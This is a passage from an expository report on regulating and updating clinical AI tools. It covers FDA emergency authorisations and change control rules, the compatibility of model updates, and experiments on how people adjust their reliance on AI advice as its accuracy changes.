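| Patients | Adults in intensive care, with or without COVID-19 | Adults in hospital with confirmed COVID-19 |
| Predictions | Need for intubation, or for drugs that support circulation, within eight hours | Need for mechanical ventilation, or for such drugs, at any time during the stay |
| Timing | Continuous | Once per stay |
| Changes to the tool | Only with the FDA's agreement | Only with the FDA's prior authorisation |

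The evidence for both CLEWICU and COViage was limited and came from past patients' records. Only 5.5% of the patients CLEWICU flagged for respiratory failure later needed intubation, according to MedTech Dive, so there were about 17 false alarms for every correct one. CLEWICU was better at identifying people at risk of low blood pressure. COViage outperformed a standard warning score in a study of 197 patients at five hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool gains FDA emergency approval to help treat COVID-19 patients*.

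The validation data that the FDA cites for COViage came from patients admitted to three hospitals between March 1 and June 3, 2020. The RECOVERY trial announced its dexamethasone results on June 16. Treatment had changed by the time the FDA authorised COViage, but the tool used only age, gender and five vital signs, none of which directly shows a patient's treatment. Clinicians could not adjust its alert thresholds, and its developer, Dascena, could not do so without going back to the FDA.

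The emergency authorisations therefore made it easier to introduce a tool, but did not give its manufacturer a way to update it independently. For both products, the FDA also waived the manufacturing-quality rules that manufacturers must follow when they carry out a change control plan. CLEW Medical had to report adverse events, but the letter did not require it to measure accuracy over time. Gradual miscalibration could easily go unreported, because a doctor who sees a patient deteriorate has little reason to blame a risk score that was a few points too low.

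CLEW Medical obtained ordinary 510(k) clearance in early 2021. BioWorld describes the cleared product as predicting hemodynamic instability (a dangerous failure of circulation) up to eight hours ahead, and does not mention respiratory failure, for which the evidence had been weaker. It is unclear whether COViage ever obtained ordinary clearance.

### Decision support that escapes review

Some hospital software needs neither authorisation nor a change control plan. In 2016, Congress excluded certain decision support from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) contains the agency's current interpretation. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

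- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns in signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports health professionals' decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets them review the basis for its recommendations independently, so they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a law firm's summary, adds that software is likely to count as a device if it gives time-critical instructions or does not show its logic. The January 2026 revision relaxed the guidance for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will generally not enforce device rules against such software if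 it meets the other conditions.

A mortality calculator with five inputs and a published formula might qualify as non-device software, depending on how hospitals use it, but software that reads chest X-rays would not. An urgent sepsis alert looks more like a device, although hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model without FDA clearance.

A hospital can recalibrate exempt software without asking the FDA, but the agency's rules don't require anyone to test the update or tell doctors about it. Developers had seldom updated the models that Saelmans and colleagues reviewed, which suggests that regulation is not the only obstacle to updating. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centers build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues against both treating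 these systems as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. The provider of a high-risk AI system must repeat the system's conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The Act requires a detailed description of these changes and of how the system will stay compliant, but does not set out a three-part plan like the FDA's.

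The EU AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess them. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its high-risk requirements to these devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as August 2, 2028. The requirements do not yet apply to these devices in December 2026 under either timetable. Manufacturers also have to follow the EU's separate rules on changes to medical devices, so an update that is exempt under the AI Act may still need review.

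Regulators are trying to align their approaches. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has issued its own guidance on predetermined change control plans for software.

### Faster updates or prior review

The argument for faster updating is strongest when a tool already in use is known to make wrong predictions. While a manufacturer waits for permission to make a correction as simple and effective as Northwell's, doctors keep seeing the wrong probabilities.

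The case for prior review is that updates can do harm before anyone notices. An error in a widely used mortality score could reach hundreds of hospitals in a day, but complete outcomes would first be available four weeks later. Manufacturers also have an incentive to choose tests that their updates will pass. A change control plan only partly addresses this incentive, because the FDA reviews the tests in advance but does not check each result before release.

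Advance approval of a plan seems reasonable for recalibration, because the manufacturer can limit the damage from a bad update beforehand. It can cap the change in every prediction, and patients scored by the same version stay in the same order. Advance approval is harder to justify for a model with new inputs or a new architecture, because such a model can fail for particular groups of patients in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

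New tools in an emergency need a different safeguard. The FDA's 2020 authorisations lasted until the government ended the emergency declaration or the agency revoked them. The agency could instead have set them to expire after a few months unless the manufacturer showed that its tool still worked on recent patients. Paulsen, the FDA's associate director for digital health, has said that agency leaders think AI needs monitoring where people use it. But manufacturers would need hospitals to supply data on patients' outcomes.

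## Experiments on updates that raise an AI's accuracy and lower its team's results

An update can pass every test in a change control plan and still lead to worse decisions if those tests cover only the software. People who use a tool for months learn where it tends to be wrong, and an update can move the errors to cases they no longer check. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to choose patients for a costly program to help prevent hospital readmission. The system predicts readmission with 95% accuracy, and after a year the doctor has learned she can trust its advice about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

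Suppose the old version gave wrong advice about 50 patients in 1,000, all of them younger, and the doctor caught every error by checking younger patients' cases herself. The new version gives wrong advice about only 20 in 1,000, but if those patients are all elderly, she acts on the wrong advice every time because she doesn't check their cases.

### The sorting game

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Each round had four steps:

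1. An object appeared, such as a blue square.
2. Marvin recommended a label, "defective" or "not defective".
3. The worker either accepted the recommendation or pressed a "compute" button, which always found the right answer but earned nothing.
4. The worker saw the result and the payment.

Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. The true labels were random, so nobody could become good at the task itself. To earn money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong and press "compute" for those.

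The game lasted 150 rounds. Marvin was initially right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice earned 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents a round on average. At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%, which raised that average to 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent.

A worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed could earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. The update could add only 15 cents to that worker's earnings over the remaining 75 rounds, less than the cost of one wrong acceptance.

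### Scores after the update

Bansal and colleagues divided the workers into three groups and gave them all the more accurate Marvin. For the first group, the pattern of errors stayed the same, so the workers had nothing to relearn. For the second, the update was compatible, meaning it introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might have failed on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares after it. For the third, the update was incompatible, and Marvin now failed on some objects it had previously judged correctly.

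Compatible updates raised the teams' scores. After the incompatible update, teams scored lower than they would have with the old, 80% accurate version. Their scores dropped at the update and levelled off again as workers learned the new pattern.

In the worst case, all of the new version's errors would fall on objects that workers had learned to accept. A worker who followed the old pattern would then earn 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round instead of 3.2. After relearning, she would earn 3.4. Each round before she relearned would therefore cost her 3 cents, which would take 15 later rounds to recover.

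Relearning when to trust an AI can be slow even when the pattern of its errors is simple. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a companion study that used the same game, describes one worker whose AI, Marvin, always failed on small circles. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and later realized that color didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. Workers generally scored lower when the pattern of errors was more complicated.

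The disruption would probably last longer in a hospital than in the game, because the game's workers saw the right answer after every round, while a doctor may wait weeks for an outcome or never hear about it. But doctors know their subject, as the workers could not, so they can sometimes recognize bad advice without knowing the tool's record.

### The compatibility score and the penalty for new errors

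To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) × A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x)).

Here h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one, and A is 1 if the recommendation for case x is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors.

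A high score does not always mean that an update causes little disruption. If a tool's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score cannot fall below 0.81, because the new version is wrong in only 15 of every 100 cases. In the sorting game, an update that scored 0.81 would therefore be the most disruptive one possible.

Ordinary training ignores the old version. It minimizes a loss, L, which for these models is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance:

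L_c = L + λ × D, where D = L if the old version was right and D = 0 if it was wrong.

The developer chooses λ. Suppose the new version predicts a 30% risk of death for a patient who later dies. The ordinary loss is −ln(0.3), or about 1.2. If the old version had correctly predicted the death and λ is 1, the loss doubles to 2.4. Training therefore puts more weight on avoiding errors in cases that the old version got right.

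Bansal and colleagues also tried rewarding the new model for copying the old model's probabilities. This worked less well because the old model was less accurate and less well calibrated.

### How compatible ordinary retraining is

To see whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates, Bansal and colleagues trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, without the penalty. They repeated this 500 times for each task and type of model:

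| Model | Task | AUROC, old version | AUROC, new version | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

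The new version always ranked cases better, but for hospital deaths the logistic regression got 60% of the old version's correct cases wrong, a score of 0.40. Most updates to working hospital tools should score higher. A new version that is at least as accurate as the old one can score that low only if the old one was right in less than 63% of cases, and a model trained on 200 examples is a weak starting point.

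The penalty made updates more compatible but less accurate. At first, raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but the closer the update came to full compatibility, the more accuracy it lost.

Users also differ in which errors they notice. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, imagine an update that raises a skin-cancer tool's accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% for moles on the face. A specialist in facial moles might stop trusting the tool altogether, or might keep following it without noticing the drop. They propose giving extra weight to the kinds of cases a particular user sees. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, but made it slightly worse for some users. A hospital that did this for every doctor would have to test and maintain many versions of the tool.

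### Repeated updates in a study of young people with diabetes

Clinical tools may need several updates, and predictions can change each time. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, studied these changes using about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicted high-risk weeks, those with more than three episodes in which blood sugar stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours. They divided each of four datasets into six periods and compared ways of retraining the model as new data arrived.

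They measured stability by the flip rate, the share of predictions that change from one version to the next. For arbitrariness, they retrained the model on slightly different random samples of the same data and checked how often the resulting models disagreed about a patient. Their fairness measures included the difference in sensitivity between groups, such as boys and girls. They compared groups by sex, age, and the income and education of the children's caregivers, with these ranges across the four comparisons:

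| Training data for each update | AUC | Gap in sensitivity between groups | Arbitrariness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.59 to 0.62 | 16 to 25 points | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| Latest period only | 0.60 to 0.61 | 13 to 20 points | 0.11 |
| Random sample of all past data | 0.64 to 0.65 | 13 to 17 points | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| All past data | 0.64 to 0.65 | 12 to 17 points | 0.07 to 0.08 |

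Bilionis and colleagues conclude that updates are necessary but need continuous monitoring. They also write that training on only the latest period consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages only partly support this, since that method produced the smallest gap in sensitivity between boys and girls.

The random sample was about as large as one period's data, so it probably did better because it covered a longer time. This suggests the patients did not change much from period to period. After a sudden change like the arrival of COVID-19, a model trained on all past data might be stable mainly because it was slow to adapt.

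Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of children from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% from higher-income ones, and for 4.2% of older children, compared with 1.3% of younger ones. In a sample of about 500, these differences amount to only a few children. The flip rate includes both corrections and new errors, and no clinicians took part, so the study does not show whether the flips would have harmed anyone's care.

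The team also tried withholding predictions for the cases least like the training data, up to a limit such as 5% of cases. This generally improved performance on the remaining cases, but it withheld predictions more often for children from poorer households. In a pandemic, far more than 5% of patients may be unlike earlier ones, so a fixed limit would let many doubtful predictions through.

### New versions of X-ray software

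Commercial updates can also change many individual results while the overall figures improve or stay the same. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a mammogram-reading program on 117,709 Norwegian breast screenings. The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists found at screening, 642 received the highest risk score from the old version and 689 from the new one. Only 11 cancers lost the highest score.

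The result was different for 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed in the two years after a screening that either missed them or took place before they had developed. The number with the highest score fell only from 90 to 89, but 24 cancers lost that score and 23 gained it. If we count the highest score as the correct answer, the update's compatibility score was 0.98 for cancers found at screening and 0.73 for interval cancers. The software could help most with interval cancers, because radiologists had not found them at screening. Both radiologists had judged the mammogram negative for 20 of the 24 cancers that lost the highest score.

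A new version can also cause problems when a setting is left unchanged. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, tested software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using images from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. People who score above a cutoff then have a laboratory test.

| Version and cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a test |
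|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, cutoff 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, cutoff 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, cutoff 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but the new version gave higher scores to people both with and without tuberculosis. At the old cutoff, it would have sent 570 more people for tests and found 17 more cases. Changing the cutoff prevented the surge in tests, but the new version was then no better than the old one at the sensitivity the program wanted. Codlin and colleagues criticize developers for giving little guidance about what changes between versions. A clinic without its own test images might notice only that its laboratory was suddenly overloaded.

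### Predicting which answers an update will break

If software could identify the cases an update is likely to get wrong, it could warn the user or fall back on the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to identify negative flips in small open-weight language models. These are answers that were right before the update and wrong after it. The negative flip rate is 1 minus the compatibility score.

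On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence predicted negative flips well (AUROC 0.82 to 0.85) when the researchers considered only questions the old model had answered correctly. Without that information, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Other signals worked better for some tasks and models, but none was best for all of them. Sheng and Lu also sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of the three cases they describe, because the old model also got some of those questions wrong.

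Another method is to train a second model on a different random sample of the same data and see where the two models' predictions differ. On eight datasets, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that this identified more of the predictions that flip after retraining than a single model's uncertainty did. But neither method shows a doctor which version is right about a particular patient, and falling back on the old version makes sense only while it still works.

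### When the old model has failed

In the sorting game, the old Marvin would have stayed 80% accurate without an update, but a crisis can change which cases a tool gets wrong even if nobody changes the software. If a pandemic made Marvin wrong about 15% of objects, all of which workers had learned to accept, their earnings would fall from 3.2 to 0.2 cents a round. Users in that position have much less to lose from a new version, because what they learned about the old one is already out of date, so the case for compatibility is weaker after a severe shift than in normal times.

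Applying the penalty for new errors to old records can do harm, because it pushes the new model to repeat answers that were right in 2019 but may now be wrong. Developers can avoid this by applying the penalty only to recent cases with known outcomes, but those cases are scarce early in a crisis. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, likewise warns that insisting on compatibility can limit how well an update corrects for dataset shift. He adds that the compatibility score is hard to calculate for conditions such as sepsis, for which doctors have no agreed definition or test.

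A new disease raises a further problem because it adds a category the old model never had. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes how, in image recognition, protecting a model's performance on old categories can make it worse at recognizing new ones. Similarly, an X-ray tool updated to preserve all of its old pneumonia diagnoses might be slow to learn to recognize COVID-19.

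Recalibration, which keeps patients in the same order, is usually less disruptive than retraining. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) proposes a version of the compatibility score for models that rank patients by risk, and recalibration would score a perfect 1 on it. But recalibration can still change which patients cross a fixed cutoff.

The earlier example of net benefit, with 1,000 patients of whom 109 die, shows how this could affect a doctor. Suppose recalibration turns the exaggerated model into the well-calibrated one:

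| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die, flagged | 93 | 65 |
| Survivors, flagged | 446 | 178 |
| Patients classified correctly | 538 | 778 |
| Death rate among unflagged patients | 3.5% | 5.8% |

The recalibration has a compatibility score of 0.95 and removes 268 false alarms. It also adds 28 errors, all of them failures to flag patients who die. The score doesn't reflect this because it counts every error equally. The recalibration is still worthwhile if a doctor would accept four false alarms to catch one such patient. But a doctor who has learned to regard unflagged patients as safe now needs to be more careful.

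A developer can explain this change by saying in one sentence that the tool now gives lower risks of death, so it flags fewer patients. Retraining can change many predictions in different directions, which is much harder to explain. Frequent updates also leave users little time to learn from experience. A doctor who sees five relevant patients a week sees about 20 between monthly updates, fewer than half the rounds that the worker in the sorting game needed to learn about small circles. When updates have to be frequent, developers should therefore prefer changes they can describe simply.

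### Telling users what an update changed

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to understand why a new version gives a different answer from the old one. He suggests that developers issue an update card with each new version, listing changes in its accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. He acknowledges that a card describes the model in general and does not explain a changed answer for a particular patient, and that frequent cards would add to doctors' workload. But unexplained changes can cause confusion and distrust, as happened early in the pandemic when advice to health workers about protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons.

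A short notice may also do little to correct the assumption that a newer version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested ways of showing people what had changed. In the experiment, 280 people corrected the moves of a software agent that collected colored balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the agent received an update, and the researchers told participants that it could make the agent better or worse.

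One group received only a text notice, and its update took effect automatically. The others watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. Some watched them on the board where they had given their corrections, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

When an update made the agent worse across a range of boards, people who had seen the most different board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, while those who had seen the familiar board did so 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. The familiar board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board, but not for judging it in general. People were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, so asking doctors whether they like an explanation would be a poor way to test it.

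The experiment supports showing doctors past patients whose predictions changed most after an update. A manufacturer could find these patients by rerunning old cases, as the FDA asks manufacturers to consider. Solomon and colleagues could calculate which version did better on each board, but a hospital needs the patients' outcomes to know which version was right. Until it has them, doctors can use the largest changes, which are available immediately, only to see where to be careful. Doctors would also need to know how common such changes are, because these patients are chosen for being extreme cases.

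### Phased release and retraining users

A hospital can reduce the risk of a bad update by introducing it in stages, starting in the background, as Mass General Brigham did with its new sepsis model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of online reactions to new chatbots, recommends keeping established models available during transitions where possible. This advice suits a chatbot better than a mortality score that has started to exaggerate everyone's risk, because some doctors would keep using the wrong numbers if the old score stayed available.

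Running two versions at once can also confuse people. Hatherley points out that a doctor who works at two hospitals could get different diagnoses for identical patients. Small organizations may also lack the resources, and Codlin and colleagues consider tuberculosis programs unlikely to run two versions in parallel. A reasonable compromise is to test the new version in the background and then switch the whole hospital on an announced date. The test should be shorter the worse the old version has become.

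Hospitals can also retrain their staff. Bansal and colleagues consider this a useful addition to compatible updates, but they doubt that experts have time for it after every update and note that the changes may be too numerous or complicated to summarize. Most staff using the tuberculosis software would need no training if someone reset the cutoff. Radiologists using the mammography software could practice on past images that the two versions scored differently, including interval cancers that no longer get the highest score. They could then learn about the changes before a patient was affected, instead of discovering them through losses as the workers in the sorting game did with money.

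## Experiments on how people change their reliance as an AI's accuracy changes

Workers in the sorting game could relearn what errors the AI made because they saw the right answer after every round. Users of real tools seldom get this feedback, and a crisis can make a tool less accurate without an update to alert them. Several experiments since 2019 have tested whether people notice how accurate an AI is and how quickly they change their reliance on it.

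### Judging an AI without seeing the answers

In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift, when the data differ from the model's training data. Lai, Carton and colleagues report in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) that people relied on the model more for such data, even though it was less accurate there. One possible reason is that unfamiliar cases are also harder for people, so they feel less sure of their own answers.

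When people get no feedback, they tend to judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) describes an experiment in which 301 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each worker made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. Most people feel sure about their answers to the first 20 cases. Three versions of the model agreed with the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of those cases, but all three were right 70% of the time. The workers were never told which predictions were correct.

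Ten harder cases came next, and all three versions gave identical advice on them. Workers followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, if the model had agreed with them earlier. The difference between the high- and low-agreement groups was a third to a half of a standard deviation, depending on the measure.

A tool's agreement with its user is a reasonable sign of accuracy as long as the user's own confident answers are right, which they may not be in a pandemic. A doctor and a tool that both learned from earlier patients can agree and both be wrong, which makes the tool look reliable. If the developer then retrains the tool on new patients, it will disagree with the doctor more often and seem less reliable to her, even though it has improved.

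### Stated and observed accuracy

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin showed workers after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. The workers' reliance then depended mostly on that figure, and how often they had agreed with the model earlier no longer had a clear effect.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports an earlier experiment on how people respond when a model's stated accuracy differs from the results they see. The researchers gave 1,994 online workers the same 40 speed-dating predictions from a model. Some workers were told that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, and others were told nothing about its accuracy. Halfway through, each worker saw her own score and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy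 affected how often workers adopted the model's predictions, but the effect was smaller after they saw the scores.

The team then varied the observed accuracy. The stated figure had at most a very small effect when the model had been right only 55% of the time, but it still had an effect when the model had been right every time. A hospital that measures a large drop in accuracy and shows it to staff can therefore expect them to judge the tool by the new figure rather than the manufacturer's old one. After a smaller drop, the old figure may still partly influence them.

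Workers also seemed to compare the model's score with their own. They generally trusted it more after learning that it had outperformed them, except when it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. This exception could lead a doctor who is right 70% of the time to rely too little on a tool whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80%, even though the tool is still more accurate than the doctor.

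### Advice from a chatbot that is always right or always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on advice from large language models. The experiments followed these steps:

1. Each person answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated her confidence in each answer.
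2. She then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each.
3. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on her group.
4. She answered each question again after discussing it. Some groups then saw the correct answer, while others did not.
5. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always argued against her original answer.

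The main measure was how many people adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation. The first experiment (123 students) showed the correct answers, and the second (128 students) did not. Both ended with a question the student felt unsure about. The third experiment (420 students) decided at random who saw the correct answers. It ended with the question each student was most confidently right about, so the chatbot was always wrong. About half of these students had conversations, with these results:

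| Student's view of the last question | Correct answers shown | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When students saw the correct answers, they adjusted how much they relied on the chatbot within a few conversations, but not completely. After four errors in a row, 61% of unsure students still took its advice, while roughly 40% would have switched by chance. When students did not see the answers, the chatbot's record made no clear difference to their reliance. The chatbot changed the minds of 89% of unsure students and led 44% of confident students to give up a correct answer.

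The chatbot that was right four times and then wrong most closely resembles a tool that works well until a crisis arrives. Among confident students, 67% of those who had seen its earlier answers confirmed followed its first wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. Feedback on a tool's past success can therefore make people more likely to follow its errors just after conditions change.

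Students sometimes noticed that the advice was bad and followed it anyway. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. In the second, without feedback, students recognized that the always-wrong chatbot made more errors than the always-right one but relied on it just as much, which a questionnaire about trust would not have shown.

The other students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint giving the chatbot's answer. When the correct answers were shown, 25% followed the final hint if the earlier hints had been right, and 6% if they had been wrong. When the correct answers weren't shown, the figures were 19% and 16%. A hospital risk score is more like a hint than a chatbot that gives reasons for its answer, so the high percentages in the table probably don't apply to it. But showing the correct answers had a similar effect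 for hints and conversations.

The fourth experiment compared chatbots with human advisers and always showed the correct answers. The participants were adults recruited online, 263 of whom made the decisions. In the last conversation, 90% adopted the answer of a chatbot that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may think past accuracy predicts a machine's next answer better than a person's, or the human advisers may have explained their correct answers badly.

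### How fast beliefs about accuracy change

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 American adults to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each task in random order. The AI was right in 30% of grammar rounds, 60% of travel rounds and 90% of picture rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

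People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy carried over between tasks. Those who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate three to four points higher, even though the tasks had little in common. Some people may rate everything highly, which could explain part of this link. But the order of tasks was random, and the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted expectations in the next when the analysis left out people's stated beliefs. A doctor who uses one AI system for several jobs might therefore trust its mortality predictions partly because it writes good discharge letters.

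Within each task, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. If a person starts with a belief p₀ that is worth S past cases, her belief after c correct answers and f errors should be

p = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

Suppose she starts at 90% with S = 10, and the tool is right in six of the next ten cases. The formula gives 75%. Someone who moves half as far ends at about 82%.

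Even full Bayesian updating is too slow after a sudden change, because the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant. If a user's 90% estimate of the AI's accuracy rested on 200 past cases, the same ten results would lower it only to 89%. An experienced user therefore needs to give her old cases less weight once conditions change.

Each 10-point increase in people's belief in the AI raised the odds that they would let it answer by about 21%, while each 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered those odds by about 14%. For someone evenly split between the two options, the first change would raise the chance of using the AI from 50% to about 55%, and the second would lower it to about 46%.

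Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the average combined two kinds of response. In 67.3% of rounds, people did not change their stated belief. When they did change it, they moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule implies, compared with 49% across all rounds. The 95% figure excludes the rounds with no change, so it doesn't show that people are good at updating.

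Rounding probably explains some of the unchanged answers. In the example above, one more correct answer would raise a belief of 90% by less than a point, and few people would move a slider for that. But the people who never changed an answer ended each task with less accurate beliefs than everyone else, about 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy compared with 21. Larger surprises made a change more likely, so a user may ignore several small signs of trouble and then revise their view all at once.

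### Whether trust falls faster than it recovers

Trust probably falls faster than it recovers, but much of the difference could come from high initial expectations. Under the same formula, with a starting belief of 90% and S = 10, one error lowers the belief to 82%, and restoring it takes nine consecutive correct answers. If the starting belief were 50%, one error would lower it as much as one correct answer would raise it. A reasonable user can therefore seem to overreact to errors when she has learned more from them than from correct answers.

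Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "starts high and is lost rather than gained". In their fourth experiment, chatbots persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them in the first conversation, so a perfect record could add little trust. But their third experiment suggests that people can gain trust too. Among confident students whose chatbot had always been right, those who saw the correct answers relied on it more than those who did not (67% against 38%). With around 50 students in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

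Some evidence suggests that errors also influence people more than correct answers do. In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, the odds that people changed their stated belief were 12% lower after a correct answer than after an equally surprising error. This may reflect greater sensitivity to failure, but it could also be because beliefs already near the top of the scale had little room to rise. Yin and colleagues cite experiments with a simulated factory line in which failures affected trust more than successes did.

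*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) tested 157 people who received help planning a course schedule. Errors by the human adviser lowered trust in the adviser, but an AI that visibly corrected those errors did not gain trust. This suggests that an AI gets little credit for catching other people's mistakes. The study is weaker evidence about how trust recovers, because each person had only one session and the AI itself did not fail. Kim and colleagues also describe research by Han and Ko in which trust dropped sharply after obvious errors and later corrections partly restored it.

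None of these experiments made an AI fail for a long period, then repaired it and measured how soon people started relying on it again. So a hospital that restores a tool after a bad wave has little evidence on how long its staff will keep ignoring it.

### Differences between online volunteers and hospital staff

Nearly all the participants were students or online workers who spent less than an hour on unfamiliar questions, and little depended on their answers. Yin and colleagues found no significant effect from paying 10 cents for each correct prediction, but this is almost no evidence about decisions that affect a patient's life. Jones and colleagues did not pay for accuracy. They also instructed their chatbots to argue for false answers, whereas the errors of most medical tools are accidental.

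Experiments that included feedback usually gave it immediately. A doctor who waits weeks to learn outcomes is more like the students who saw no answers, so she would probably adjust her reliance on the AI more slowly than the experiments with feedback suggest.

Expertise might protect her, because people who were confident and right were harder to mislead. But self-rated expertise did not help students resist the chatbot, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Doctors know far more about medicine than these students knew about physics, but early in a pandemic their confidence comes partly from treating patients with other diseases. Professional weather forecasters, covered in a later section, are a better test of experts who soon learn the outcome.

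### A procedure for users

These findings favor a written record over a general impression. A doctor could keep one as follows:

1. She writes down her own answer before looking at the tool's, and adds the outcome when she learns it.
2. She counts only recent cases, and starts a new record after a clear break such as a new treatment or a software update.
3. She divides the cases into a few types that she chose in advance, such as older and younger patients.
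4. For each type, she compares the tool's record with her own and follows whichever has done better.
5. Where she has too few outcomes, she uses a default that she and her colleagues agreed on beforehand.

The following invented record shows why the types matter:

| Patients | Cases | Tool right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | 60 | 50 (83%) | 43 (72%) |
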